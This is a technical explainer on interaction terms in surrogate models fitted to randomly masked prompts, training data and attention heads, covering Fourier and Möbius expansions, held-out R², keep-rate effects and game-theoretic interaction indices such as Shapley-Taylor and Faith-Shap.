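# Interaction terms in surrogate models fitted to randomly masked inputs, training data and model components

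## What does a surrogate fitted on random masks predict, and what does an interaction term add?

A surrogate model is a simple function that people study in place of a complicated system. Machine learning researchers use surrogates to find which parts of a prompt, a training set or a network an output depends on. They repeatedly remove parts at random, record the original model's output each time, and fit a function that predicts the output from which parts remain.

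Most surrogates are linear. A linear surrogate gives each part a fixed score and adds up the scores of the parts that are present, so it can't represent one part mattering only when another is present. An interaction term can represent this by giving a combination of parts its own extra score, but there are far more combinations to score than parts.

### Drawing masks and recording outputs

Researchers first choose n parts. A mask is a string of n ones and zeros, with a 1 for each part to keep and a 0 for each part to remove. S is the set of kept parts, and the value function v(S) is the model's measured output when only those parts remain. Six parts have 2⁶ = 64 possible masks, few enough to try them all, but a hundred parts have about 10³⁰, so researchers sample. They keep each part with some probability p, the keep rate, which is often one half. They run the model under each sampled mask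 and fit the surrogate to the pairs of masks and outputs. Then they compare the surrogate's predictions with the model's outputs on new masks not used in the fit.

The output has to be a single number, which someone has to choose. For a classifier it is commonly a logit, the raw score for one class before the model turns scores into probabilities. Text generation has no such obvious choice. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), a paper on finding interactions in long inputs, measures how likely the model is to give its original answer to the full prompt once parts of that prompt are removed.

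### Three kinds of removal

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) applies this scheme to prompts, training data and attention heads. The same group's overview, *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026), treats all three as ablation, which means measuring influence by removing something and observing what changes. The removal operation is different in each case.

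In a prompt, the parts are words or sentences, or patches of a picture if the model also takes images. Removing a word means replacing it with a neutral placeholder token, which keeps its position. For pictures, Kang and colleagues blur the patch. Each mask requires one run of the model. The model may react to the placeholder, since it is still an input. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) lists the known weaknesses: filling a region with zeros or with the dataset's average can add grey or black dots that carry information of their own, and blurring removes fine detail but leaves the coarse shapes.

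When the parts are training examples, removing one means training the model without it. Computing v(S) therefore requires training a new model from scratch on the examples in S and evaluating it on a fixed test input. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) did this with CIFAR-10, a standard image set with 50,000 training photographs. Each mask kept a random subset of a fixed size, and the output was the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the wrong ones. They trained 300,000 networks on subsets of half the photographs, which would take about a week at their rate of 40,000 a day on an eight-GPU machine. The same networks can be used for every test image, since only the evaluation changes.

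Two training runs on the same subset produce different networks because their random seeds differ, so v(S) is random here. Ilyas and colleagues stress that a datamodel, their name for a surrogate over training examples, describes a training procedure rather than any single trained network.

In the third setting, the masked parts are attention heads, the parallel units in each layer of a language model that carry information from one position in the text to another. Butler and colleagues worked with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, and took three layers at a time, so n was 96. They removed a head by setting its output to zero and scaled up what remained in the layer to compensate. v(S) was the share of 120 multiple-choice questions on US history that the masked model answered correctly. This method requires no retraining, and at 1.7 seconds per mask, they collected 5,000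 masks in about two and a half hours.

A network retrained without some examples adapts to their absence, but a network whose heads are zeroed after training has no chance to adapt and may run in a state it never encountered in training. So a photograph's score estimates the effect of leaving it out of training, while a head's score estimates the effect of removing it from an already trained network, even when the same regression produced both scores.

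### One score per part, and one per pair

Let mᵢ be the mask's entry for part i. The linear surrogate is

g(m) = b₀ + Σ bᵢmᵢ

where b₀ is the predicted output with everything removed and bᵢ is the amount that part i adds whenever it is present, in any company.

Three well-known methods start from this formula. LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in 2016, fits a sparse linear function and gives more weight to masks that remove little. KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee in 2017, gives the most weight to masks that keep almost everything or almost nothing, and its coefficients approximate Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a payoff among players. The datamodels method, from 2022, fits one linear function for each target image, with a penalty that pushes many of the 50,000 scores to zero.

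The second-order surrogate adds a score for every pair:

g(m) = b₀ + Σ bᵢmᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼmᵢmⱼ

The last sum runs over all pairs with i < j. The product mᵢmⱼ equals 1 only when both parts are present, so bᵢⱼ contributes to the prediction only then. A third-order surrogate adds terms for triples in the same way. (Terms based on whether an odd or even number of parts is present can express the same functions.) Six words form 15 pairs, 96 heads form 4,560, and the examples in the CIFAR-10 training set form about 1.25 billion.

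What a pair score measures is easiest to see from the discrete derivative, which Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, take as their starting point. For two parts i and j it is

v(ij) − v(i) − v(j) + v(none)

The terms can be grouped as [v(ij) − v(j)] − [v(i) − v(none)]. The first bracket is the effect of adding i when j is present, and the second is the effect of adding i when j is absent. If the two effects are equal, the derivative is zero and single scores are enough for this pair. A positive value means synergy, where each part adds more when the other is present. A negative value means redundancy, where the parts' contributions partly overlap. Kang and colleagues found both in one photograph of a dog playing with a basketball. Patches of the dog interacted positively with patches of the ball in producing the caption, but negatively with one another.

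"None" here means that neither i nor j is present. The other parts can be present or absent, and Tsai and colleagues define the derivative separately for each combination of present and absent parts.

Kang and colleagues use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as their running example, with a classifier that scores how positive a review is. Masking "never" turns the score from positive to negative. Methods that score single words assign positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails", which is odd for "fails". A small calculation shows how this can happen. The outputs in the table are invented; only the signs in the first and third rows follow the paper. The other four words stay unmasked in every row.

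| Version of the sentence | Output v | Best linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Her acting never fails to impress | 4 | 2.5 |
| Her acting ___ ___ to impress | 1 | −0.5 |
| Her acting ___ fails to impress | −1 | 0.5 |
| Her acting never ___ to impress | 0 | 1.5 |

Without "never", the word "fails" lowers the output by 2, from 1 to −1. With "never", it raises the output by 4, from 0 to 4. The least-squares linear surrogate has only one coefficient for "fails", which is the average of these two effects, +1. The coefficient for "never" is likewise an average, +2, so both words appear to be positive. The linear prediction is off by 1.5 in every row. For "Her acting ___ fails to impress", it is positive although the actual output is −1, so the surrogate misses the reversal in the effect of "fails".

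The discrete derivative is 4 − 0 − (−1) + 1 = 6. A second-order surrogate with b₀ = 1, a score of −1 for "never", −2 for "fails" and +6 for the pair reproduces all four rows. Both single-word scores have the opposite sign from those in the linear surrogate. The linear surrogate averages the effect of "fails" over the presence and absence of "never", whereas the second-order surrogate's score for "fails" is its effect when "never" is absent. Comparisons of single scores across surrogates of different order can therefore easily mislead.

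When only two words can be masked, the pair score equals the discrete derivative exactly. When all six words can be masked and every mask has equal weight, the formulas in the two papers imply that the least-squares pair score is the average of the derivative over the 16 ways of keeping or removing the other four words. If two words reinforce each other in half of these contexts and undercut each other in the rest, their pair score can be near zero, and only terms of third order or higher will capture how their interaction depends on the other words.

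### Held-out R²

The second-order surrogate's perfect fit in the table is no achievement. It has four coefficients for four outputs and would fit any four numbers. In a least-squares fit, extra terms can only improve the match to the data that went into the fit, so a fair comparison between orders needs masks that the fit never used. The usual measure is

R² = 1 − Σ(v(S) − g(S))² / Σ(v(S) − v̄)²

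with both sums over the test masks and v̄ the mean output. A value of 1 means that every prediction is exact. A value of 0 means that the surrogate does no better than someone who always guesses the mean, and a negative value means that it does worse. On the four rows above, the linear surrogate has squared errors adding up to 9 against a total variation of 14, which gives an R² of about 0.36. Several papers call the same quantity faithfulness.

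Kang and colleagues computed it on 10,000 random test masks for each input and averaged over inputs. For movie reviews of 32 to 63 words, where the test masks are almost certain to be new, a linear regression reached 0.68 and a second-order regression 0.90. These figures are for one small classifier on one task, but the gap is large. KernelSHAP scored −0.25 on the same reviews. As Kang and colleagues point out, Shapley values are meant to add up to the output on the full text, and meeting that requirement doesn't make them good at predicting outputs for half-masked text. The low score therefore doesn't prove that the implementation was faulty.

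R² also depends on the masks used in the test. At a keep rate of one half, nearly every mask of a hundred-word prompt keeps between 35 and 65 words. A surrogate can predict the outputs for these masks well and still mispredict the effect of deleting one word from the intact prompt, which is often what a user wants to know. Ilyas and colleagues faced a similar choice when masking training data. They trained networks on subsets of 10, 20, 50 and 75 per cent, because the size that gave the most useful datamodels varied by application.

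Prediction is the common test because anyone can check it by running the model on a new mask and subtracting the surrogate's prediction from the model's output. Nobody has to judge whether a list of important words looks sensible, which is a poor guide because a reader who trusted the positive score for "never" would have no warning about "fails". The test also allows surrogates of every order to be compared on the same scale, and it matches how people use the results when they drop training examples or prune heads.

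For attention heads, Butler and colleagues instead used the surrogate to choose which heads to keep, then measured the pruned model's accuracy on the 111 history questions they had set aside. This tests the surrogate only at the masks it rates most highly, so a surrogate can do well if it ranks the best masks correctly, even if it predicts the rest badly.

A surrogate doesn't explain how the model computes its output. Butler and colleagues use their method to answer "what combinations of inputs matter?" and leave the question of how the model computes with those inputs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings. Two networks that gave the same output under every mask would receive the same surrogate, even if they worked differently inside. A pair score of 6 for "never" and "fails" shows that the two words act jointly on the output, but it doesn't identify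 which layer combines them. Surrogates over attention heads are closer to an account of the internal workings, because the heads are parts of the network. But these surrogates still only predict the accuracy of a model that lacks certain heads, and finding out what those heads were doing requires examining the network's internal computations.

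## How much of a model's behavior can a linear surrogate miss?

A linear surrogate can miss none, some or all of the variation in a model's output. The share it misses depends on how the parts combine and how many of them the masks remove. Exact formulas for both effects come from writing the value function v as a sum with one term for every set of parts.

### Two ways to expand the value function

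With n parts there are 2ⁿ masks, so v can be written as a list of 2ⁿ numbers. A sum with one adjustable weight for each set of parts, including the empty set, has 2ⁿ weights, which is exactly enough to reproduce any such list.

The Möbius expansion builds the sum from AND terms. The term for a set T is active only when every part in T is present, so the output for a mask is the total weight of all the sets that survive in it:

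v(S) = Σ a(T), over all sets T contained in S

The weights a(T) are the Möbius coefficients. An alternating sum recovers them from the outputs:

a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), over all sets T contained in S

where |S| is the number of parts in S. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023), a paper on game-theoretic interaction scores, works through the case of two parts. The coefficient of a single part is the output with that part alone minus the output with nothing, and the coefficient of the pair is the discrete derivative. The second-order surrogate for "never" and "fails", with its coefficients of 1, −1, −2 and 6, was therefore a complete Möbius expansion. Computing one in full takes 2ⁿ runs of the model and on the order of n2ⁿ steps of arithmetic, according to *Learning to Understand* (2024).

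The Fourier expansion uses parity terms instead. Let xᵢ = 2mᵢ − 1, which is +1 when part i is present and −1 when it is missing. The term for T is the product of the xᵢ in T. It equals +1 if an even number of those parts is missing and −1 if an odd number is:

v = Σ F(T) · (product of xᵢ over T), over all sets T

Each Fourier coefficient F(T) is the average, over all 2ⁿ masks, of the output times the parity term. For the empty set, this is the mean output. Kang et al. and Butler et al. use the opposite sign convention, with −1 for a part that is present, which flips the signs of the odd-order coefficients but does not change their squares.

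Substituting mᵢ = (1 + xᵢ)/2 into the AND terms converts one expansion into the other:

F(T) = Σ a(S) / 2^|S|, over all sets S that contain T

a(T) = 2^|T| Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) F(S), over all sets S that contain T

In the example with "never" and "fails", the Fourier coefficients are 1 for the mean, 1 for "never", 0.5 for "fails" and 1.5 for the pair. The pair's Möbius coefficient is 4 × 1.5 = 6, as before. The coefficient of "fails" changes sign between the Fourier and Möbius expansions, just as its score did between the linear and second-order surrogates.

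An AND term of order k expands into 2ᵏ parity terms, each with weight 1/2ᵏ, while a parity term of order k expands into 2ᵏ AND terms with weights as large as 2ᵏ. A function with few interactions in one expansion can therefore have many in the other. Kang and colleagues chose parity terms partly because an earlier algorithm based on AND terms amplified noise. Neither conversion creates terms of a higher order, so the best surrogate of a given order makes the same predictions whether it is written with AND terms or parity terms.

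### The variance splits by order

Suppose the masks have a keep rate of one half. The product of two different parity terms is again a parity term, for the parts that belong to one set but not both, and it averages to zero. Parity terms are therefore uncorrelated, and since each has a square of 1, the variance of the output is

Var(v) = Σ F(T)², over all non-empty sets T

Let Bₖ be the part of this sum that comes from sets of exactly k parts, the Fourier energy of order k. A linear surrogate has only a constant and n single scores, so it can match the mean and the first-order coefficients exactly but cannot reduce the error from the other terms. The best linear surrogate therefore has an average squared error of B₂ + B₃ + … + Bₙ, and its R² is B₁ divided by the total variance. Adding pair terms removes B₂ from the error, adding triples removes B₃, and so on.

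In the "never fails" example, B₁ is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25 and B₂ is 1.5² = 2.25. The linear R² is 1.25/3.5, or 0.36, which matches the earlier calculation from row-by-row squared errors. Möbius coefficients don't split the variance this way, because AND terms overlap. In the same example, their squares, excluding the constant, add up to 41, while the variance is 3.5.

*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) proves the result for linear datamodels at any keep rate. It also shows that the best linear score for a part is the average effect of adding it, taken over random masks of all the other parts. At a keep rate of one half, this average is 2F(i). The lasso penalty that Ilyas and colleagues used shrinks every first-order coefficient by a fixed amount and sets any coefficient smaller than that amount to zero. A surrogate fitted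 with this penalty therefore misses some first-order energy as well, even with unlimited data.

The split also helps interpret published scores. Kang and colleagues report a linear R² of 0.68 on movie reviews. The best linear fit must score at least as high, so first-order terms account for at least 68 per cent of the variance on average and interactions for at most 32 per cent. Their second-order regression explained most of the remaining variance, so most of the interaction energy in those reviews seems to be in pairs.

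Butler and colleagues did the same analysis for attention heads. They compared the first three, middle three and last three layers of their Llama model, and found that the share of energy in interactions, especially between heads of the same layer, rises markedly with depth. They measured the energy of a fitted surrogate, so the comparison omits any interaction that the fit missed.

### AND, OR and XOR of two parts

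Even with two parts, different behaviors can produce the same linear scores. Suppose the output is 1 when the model answers a question correctly and 0 when it doesn't. If the answer requires facts from two passages, the output is an AND of the two. If either passage contains the whole answer, the output is an OR. If the output is 1 only when exactly one passage is present, it is an XOR. An XOR is harder to picture in a prompt, but it is the worst case for a linear fit. The table assumes a keep rate of one half.

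| | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficients: each part, pair | 0, 1 | 1, −1 | 1, −2 |
| Fourier coefficients: each part, pair | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, −1/4 | 0, −1/2 |
| R² of the best linear surrogate | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Linear score of each part | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Predicted loss from removing one part of the full input | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| True loss from removing one part of the full input | 1 | 0 | −1 |

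The linear surrogates for AND and OR have the same R² and the same scores. They differ only in the constant, which is −1/4 for AND and +1/4 for OR, and it cancels in the difference between any two predictions from the same surrogate. Both surrogates predict that deleting one passage from the full prompt lowers the output by half a point, but the actual drop is a full point for AND and zero for OR. Both correctly predict a drop of 1 when both passages are deleted. The sign of the pair coefficient distinguishes the two functions, but a linear surrogate has no pair coefficient.

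For XOR the best linear surrogate is the constant 1/2. Each passage helps when the other is absent and hurts when it is present, and the two effects cancel exactly. A reader of the scores would conclude that neither passage matters, though removing either one flips the output. (The same cancellation happens for parities of more parts, where pair terms fail too.)

### Other keep rates

At a keep rate p other than one half, the xᵢ no longer average to zero and the parity terms become correlated. The remedy is to replace xᵢ with

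φᵢ = (mᵢ − p) / √(p(1 − p))

which has mean 0 and variance 1 at keep rate p, and equals xᵢ when p is one half. *A Lower Bound for the Fourier Entropy of Boolean Functions* (2025) sets out this basis for masks of zeros and ones. Products of the φᵢ are again uncorrelated, so the variance still splits by order and the linear surrogate still misses the energy of order two and above.

The coefficients themselves change, however. *A Fourier View of REINFORCE* (2018), a paper on reinforcement learning, makes the point in general: the Fourier coefficients of a function depend on the probabilities of its inputs as well as on the function. Möbius coefficients depend only on the outputs, so they stay the same at every keep rate. Substituting mᵢ = p + √(p(1 − p)) φᵢ into the Möbius expansion gives the relation between the two:

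F(T) = (p(1 − p))^(|T|/2) × (average discrete derivative of T)

The average is over random masks of the parts outside T. The derivative for a single part is the effect of adding that part, and for larger sets it extends the pair formula with the same pattern of alternating signs.

The keep rate p affects this formula in two ways. A term's energy contains the factor p(1 − p) once for each part in the term, and this factor is 0.25 at a keep rate of 0.5 but 0.09 at 0.9. Masks that remove few parts therefore tend to reduce high-order energy, since they seldom remove two interacting parts together. The keep rate also determines which contexts the average derivative covers, which can have the opposite effect.

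For the AND function, adding one part has an effect of 1 if the other is present and 0 if it isn't, so the average effect is p. For OR the average effect is 1 − p, and for XOR it is 1 − 2p. The pair derivatives are 1, −1 and −2 at every keep rate p. Putting these values into the formula for R² gives the first columns of the next table. In the last two columns, the surrogate is fitted at one keep rate and tested on masks drawn at another.

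| | Linear R² at keep rate p | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | Fitted at 0.5, tested at 0.9 | Fitted at 0.9, tested at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 2p/(1+p) | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| OR | 2(1−p)/(2−p) | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.18 | −5.31 | 0.10 |
| XOR | (1−2p)²/(1−2p+2p²) | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 | −0.69 | −1.69 |

The functions are the same in every column. When a tenth of the parts are masked, a linear surrogate is nearly perfect for AND, adequate for XOR and almost useless for OR. When nine tenths are masked, it is nearly perfect for OR and almost useless for AND. Whether a model needs interaction terms therefore depends on the masks. A linear surrogate that scores well at one keep rate can do worse than predicting the mean at another, as the XOR surrogate does when it is fitted at 0.9 and tested at 0.5. A second-order surrogate would fit all three functions exactly at any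 keep rate, because a function of two parts has no higher-order terms.

The R² for OR is low at a keep rate of 0.9 because the output hardly varies. It is 1 for the 99 per cent of masks that keep at least one part. The surrogate's average squared error is 0.0081, the same as for AND. The surrogate gives each part a score of 0.1, so it predicts a loss of 0.1 from a single removal. The true loss is 0, so this prediction is more accurate than the 0.5 from the surrogate fitted at one half, which had a much better R². The surrogate makes a large error on the 1 per cent of masks that remove both parts, where it predicts 0.81 and the output is 0. Masks with a high keep rate are a sensible choice for predicting small deletions, but they provide very little information about what happens when redundant parts are removed together.

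Ilyas and colleagues describe the same effect in training data, using the example of a typical photograph of a plane against a blue sky. If each training subset keeps nearly all the photographs, it always contains many other planes on blue skies, so the network classifies the photograph well every time and the margin barely changes. The surrogate may then give each of those planes a score near zero, even though their joint effect is large. Smaller subsets sometimes leave out most of the group, and the linear fit then divides the group's effect among its members. Small subsets work less well for an unusual photograph that depends on two or three training examples, because they nearly always lack some of those examples, and the fit may spread their influence over many others.

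They support this account with a toy classifier and a simulated regression, in which small subsets gave better predictions for large subpopulations and large subsets gave better predictions for small ones. They also show a CIFAR-10 photograph whose near-duplicates in the training set received the top scores at a subset size of 10 per cent but not at 50 per cent. Each subset size was better at predicting some kinds of removal and worse at others. Their subsets have a fixed size, whereas the formulas above assume that each part is kept or removed independently. With 50,000 photographs, the difference is slight.

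How well a surrogate fitted at one keep rate predicts behavior at a nearby rate has to be measured. Saunshi and colleagues acknowledge that an arbitrary function could behave very differently at 0.5 and 0.6, but they expect a trained network to change little when its training set grows by a fifth. For the two-part functions, the linear R² changes only moderately between those rates, falling from 0.67 to 0.57 for OR and rising from 0 to 0.08 for XOR. The expectation has less support for attention heads, because the network is not retrained when they are masked.

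### Removing a group of parts

Users of a datamodel often want to know what happens if a whole group of training examples goes, such as everything from one source. A linear surrogate answers by adding up the group's scores. Saunshi and colleagues derive the exact error of this answer when the rest of the training set is a random subset with keep rate p. The average loss from deleting a group I is

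p Σ bᵢ − Σ (−1)^|T| (p/(1 − p))^(|T|/2) F(T)

The first sum is over the members of the group, and bᵢ is the linear score of member i. The factor p appears because deleting an example makes no difference if the random subset had already left it out. The second sum, which the linear surrogate omits, is over all sets of two or more members of the group.

In the OR example at a keep rate of 0.9, the first sum gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The pair's Fourier coefficient is only −0.09, but the factor in front of it is 9, so the pair's term adds 0.81. The true average loss is 0.99, more than five times the linear prediction. At this keep rate, the factor triples with each additional part in T. A linear surrogate can therefore miss a large group effect even when the missed energy is small. Saunshi and colleagues prove an upper limit of √(B₂ + B₃ + …) / (1 − p)^(|I|/2) on the omitted terms, which grows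 exponentially with the size of the group.

They give an example in which the growth actually occurs. Suppose a network classifies a test image correctly exactly when its training set contains more than half of a collection of related images. With a keep rate above one half, random training subsets nearly always contain more than half of a large collection, so each image has a tiny average effect. Deleting a sizeable part of the collection has an effect exponentially larger than the sum of the deleted images' average effects.

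Ilyas and colleagues found a very different pattern in real networks, where the effect of removing more examples grew roughly in proportion to their number, or more slowly. Saunshi and colleagues suggest that the choice of output may explain the difference, because Ilyas and colleagues predicted the margin rather than the probability of a correct answer. If the probability is an S-shaped function of how many related images are present, the log odds, a closely related margin, is exactly linear in that number and has no interactions. This explanation is plausible, but Saunshi and colleagues derived it from a constructed function and did not test it by fitting surrogates to both outputs of the same networks.

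### Estimating the miss without fitting a surrogate

Fitting and testing a datamodel to find its linear residual can take a number of training runs proportional to the number of examples. Saunshi and colleagues estimated the residual directly from pairs of overlapping training sets.

They draw a random training set and then make a second one from it. For each example, the second set copies the first set's choice with probability ρ and otherwise makes a fresh choice at the same keep rate. They train a network on each set, multiply the two outputs for the test image, and average the product over many pairs. A Fourier term of order k contributes to this average only in proportion to ρᵏ, since all k of its parts have to be copied for the two outputs to share it. The average product, which they call noise stability, is therefore

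h(ρ) = B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + … + Bₙρⁿ

where B₀ is the squared mean. Measuring h at a few small values of ρ and fitting a low-degree polynomial gives B₀ and B₁. At ρ = 1 the two sets are identical, and h(1) is the sum of all the energies. The linear residual is h(1) − B₀ − B₁. For the two-part AND at a keep rate of one half, h(ρ) works out to (1 + 2ρ + ρ²)/16, and the residual of 1/16 can be read off as the coefficient of ρ².

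For outputs within a fixed range, the new method provably needs at most about 1/ε³ evaluations to estimate the residual to within ε, however many training examples there are. Ordinary regression can need a number of evaluations proportional to N/ε², where N is the number of examples. The new method's requirement grows faster as ε shrinks, so its advantage is greatest when N is large and a rough estimate is enough. It estimates how much a linear surrogate would miss, but it gives no scores to show which examples matter or which ones interact.

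Their experiment used a pool of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and a keep rate of one half. For each of three overlaps (ρ = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2), they drew 600 pairs of training sets. They trained ten networks on every set to average out the effect of the random seed, for a total of 12,000 networks per overlap, each taking about 30 seconds. They then estimated the residual for 1,000 test images. The residual was less than 10 per cent of the total energy for almost half of the images, and they conclude that a good linear fit exists for the majority.

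That percentage is not 1 − R², because the total energy includes the squared mean. If an image has an average margin of 5 and a variance of 1, its total energy is 26. A surrogate that predicts 5 for every training set has an R² of 0 but leaves a residual of only 4 per cent. Saunshi and colleagues acknowledge that their linear approximations include constants. They also report that the fit is best for images that the networks classify confidently, rightly or wrongly, and much worse near the decision boundary. Some of that pattern would appear even if R² were the same for every image, because dividing by a total that includes the squared mean lowers the percentage for images with large margins.

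The same estimates can give R² as B₁ / (h(1) − B₀). This ratio would be less stable for images whose margin hardly varies, because it divides one small difference by another. The estimates already depend somewhat on the overlaps used. The residuals from ρ = 0.05 and 0.1 ranked the test images similarly to those from ρ = 0.1 and 0.2, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. Switching from a second-degree to a third-degree polynomial made little difference.

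## How do the interaction indices differ, and which of them can predict?

An interaction index assigns scores to sets of parts up to a chosen order k. If the value function v has no terms above order k, its Möbius coefficients are the obvious scores, because adding them up reproduces every output. Most models also have terms above order k, and the indices differ mainly in how they allocate the weight of those terms.

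Five interaction indices are in common use: Shapley interaction, Banzhaf interaction, Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf. With the last three, adding the scores of all the sets that a mask leaves intact gives a prediction, as it does with a surrogate's coefficients. The scores of the first two cannot be used this way, and adding them can give predictions that are far too large.

### Averages of the discrete derivative

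The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices come from cooperative game theory, where the parts are players and v(S) is what the players in S can earn together. Both are averages of the discrete derivative, which for a set S in the presence of other parts T is

Δ(S; T) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|L|) v(T ∪ L), over all sets L contained in S

The derivative extends the four-term formula for pairs to larger sets. For a triple, it is the change in a pair's derivative when the third part is added. When T is empty, the derivative equals the Möbius coefficient a(S).

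The Banzhaf interaction index gives every context T the same weight:

Banzhaf(S) = Σ Δ(S; T) / 2^(n−|S|), over all sets T that share no part with S

The Shapley interaction index gives every size of context the same weight, and divides it equally among the contexts of that size:

Shapley(S) = Σ [|T|! (n−|S|−|T|)! / (n−|S|+1)!] Δ(S; T), over the same sets T

With ten other parts, the Shapley index gives 1/11 of its weight to the context in which all ten are present, while the Banzhaf index gives that context 1/1024. The Shapley index therefore depends much more on behavior near the intact input and the fully masked one.

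For single parts, the two formulas give the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value. Neither formula contains k, so a part keeps the same score whether or not pairs are also scored. Adding up the scores therefore counts interactions twice. In the "never fails" example, the Shapley interaction scores are +2 for "never", +1 for "fails" and +6 for the pair. Adding these to 1, the output with both words masked, predicts 10 for the full sentence, but the true output is 4. The prediction is 6 too high because each word's own score already includes half of the pair's 6.

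### The Shapley axioms leave the scores open

Shapley values are popular in large part because they are provably the only values that satisfy four requirements, called axioms. Each axiom has a natural version for sets of parts.

Linearity means that if an output is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. Symmetry means that two parts with the same effect in every context receive the same scores, alone and in combination with others. The dummy axiom gives a score of zero to a part that never changes the output, and to every set containing it. Efficiency requires the scores of all non-empty sets to add up to the output on the full input minus the output with everything removed.

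*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) reproduces the proof for order one. A pure AND of r parts outputs 1 when all r are present and 0 otherwise. Parts outside the AND are dummies and get a score of 0. The r members are interchangeable, so symmetry makes their scores equal, and efficiency makes those scores add up to 1, so each member gets 1/r. Every value function is a weighted sum of ANDs, with the Möbius coefficients as weights, so linearity fixes the scores for all other functions.

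The argument breaks down as soon as pairs have scores too. For an AND of three parts, symmetry gives all singles one score s and all pairs one score t, and efficiency requires only that

3s + 3t = 1

Any s is allowed, as long as t makes up the difference. For example, an index can give each part its Shapley value, which is 1/3 here, and every pair a score of zero, and it can do the same for all other functions. An interaction index can therefore satisfy all four axioms without reporting any interactions. Raising the maximum order k leaves more freedom, because a large AND has k sizes of subset to score and still only one equation.

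### The recursive axiom

Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players in cooperative games*, kept the linearity, dummy and symmetry axioms and added a recursive axiom. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Technical Note*, explain this axiom as follows. The interaction of a set containing part i is the interaction of the set's other members when i is always present, minus their interaction when i is always absent. For a pair i and j, this is the score of j when i is always present, minus the score of j when i is always absent.

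The axiom determines the interaction scores of all larger sets from the scores of single elements. Starting from Shapley values gives the Shapley interaction index, and starting from Banzhaf values gives the Banzhaf interaction index. The Shapley interaction index generally isn't efficient over all sets, because Shapley values alone add up to the whole change in output. Adding pair scores makes the total wrong unless they sum to zero.

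Tsai and colleagues consider the recursive axiom less natural than the original four because its main use is to guarantee uniqueness. Gevaert and Saeys describe the same criticism and a replacement axiom with a clearer meaning. A set of parts is a partnership if its members have no effect until all of them are present. A partnership behaves like a single part, so its joint score should equal the score it would get if it were merged into one part. Any two parts of a three-part AND form a partnership. Merging them leaves a two-part AND, in which each part has a Shapley value of 1/2, so every pair in the three-part AND has a Shapley interaction score of 1/2.

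The Banzhaf indices satisfy 2-efficiency instead of efficiency. This means that merging two parts gives a single part whose score is the sum of their separate scores. In the three-part AND, each part has a Banzhaf value of 1/4, and two of them merged have a value of 1/2.

There is a reasonable defense of interaction scores that don't sum to the total. Gevaert and Saeys point out that the payoff in a game goes to players, and it would be odd to pay i, then pay j, and then pay the pair as well. In that setting, the interaction scores are extra information about which players work well together. Gevaert and Saeys think a model is different because its single and joint effects are separate components of one behavior, so it makes sense to divide the output among all of them.

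### Shapley-Taylor

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) restored efficiency over all sets and replaced the recursive axiom with one called interaction distribution. Under this axiom, a pure AND of the parts in T gives no score to a smaller subset of T unless that subset has exactly k members. In the three-part AND with k = 2, the single scores are therefore zero, and efficiency makes each pair score 1/3. In general, an AND of r parts, where r is at least k, gives 1/C(r, k) to each of its subsets of size k, where C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from r.

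For sets smaller than k, the resulting scores are plain Möbius coefficients. For sets of size k they are

ShapleyTaylor(S) = (k/n) Σ Δ(S; T) / C(n−1, |T|), over all sets T that share no part with S

Dhamdhere and colleagues also describe the top-order score of a set S as an average over random orderings of all the parts. For each ordering, they take the derivative of S in the context of the parts that come before every member of S. In the three-part AND, a pair's derivative is 1 if the remaining part comes before both members and 0 otherwise. The remaining part comes first in a third of the orderings, so the pair's score is 1/3. The Shapley interaction index has a similar description, but the pair is joined into one item before ordering. With only two items to order, the remaining part comes first half the time, so the score is 1/2.

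The name refers to a Taylor expansion. Let V(p) be the average output when every part has keep rate p, so that V(0) is the output with everything removed and V(1) is the output on the full input. A first-order expansion around p = 0, with its exact remainder, is

V(1) − V(0) = V′(0) + ∫ (1 − p) V″(p) dp, for p from 0 to 1

A part's single score is the effect of adding it to an empty input, and the slope V′(0) is the sum of these scores. The second derivative V″(p) is twice the sum of the average pair derivatives at keep rate p, so the remainder splits into one term per pair. For the three-part AND, V(p) = p³. Its slope at zero is 0, and the remainder is the integral of 6p(1 − p) from 0 to 1, which is 1. All the output goes to the three pairs, 1/3 each.

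With a higher k, the expansion runs to order k − 1, and the index divides the remainder, which contains all terms of order k and above, among the sets of size k. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the top order "reductive", since its scores mix interactions of several sizes, and that a larger k lessens the problem but makes the explanation longer.

### Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf

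Tsai and colleagues took a different route back to uniqueness, through regression. Shapley values solve a weighted least-squares problem, in which the linear surrogate has to match v on all masks and a mask that keeps the set S has the weight

μ(S) = (n − 1) / (C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|))

This weight is infinite for the empty and full masks, so the fit must be exact on those two. The other masks get the KernelSHAP weights. With 11 parts, a mask that keeps one or ten parts has 126 times the weight of a mask that keeps five.

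Faith-Shap uses the same weights and the same two exact constraints, but it includes all terms up to order k. Its scores are therefore the coefficients of the best-fitting polynomial of order k under Shapley weights. At order one, they are the Shapley values.

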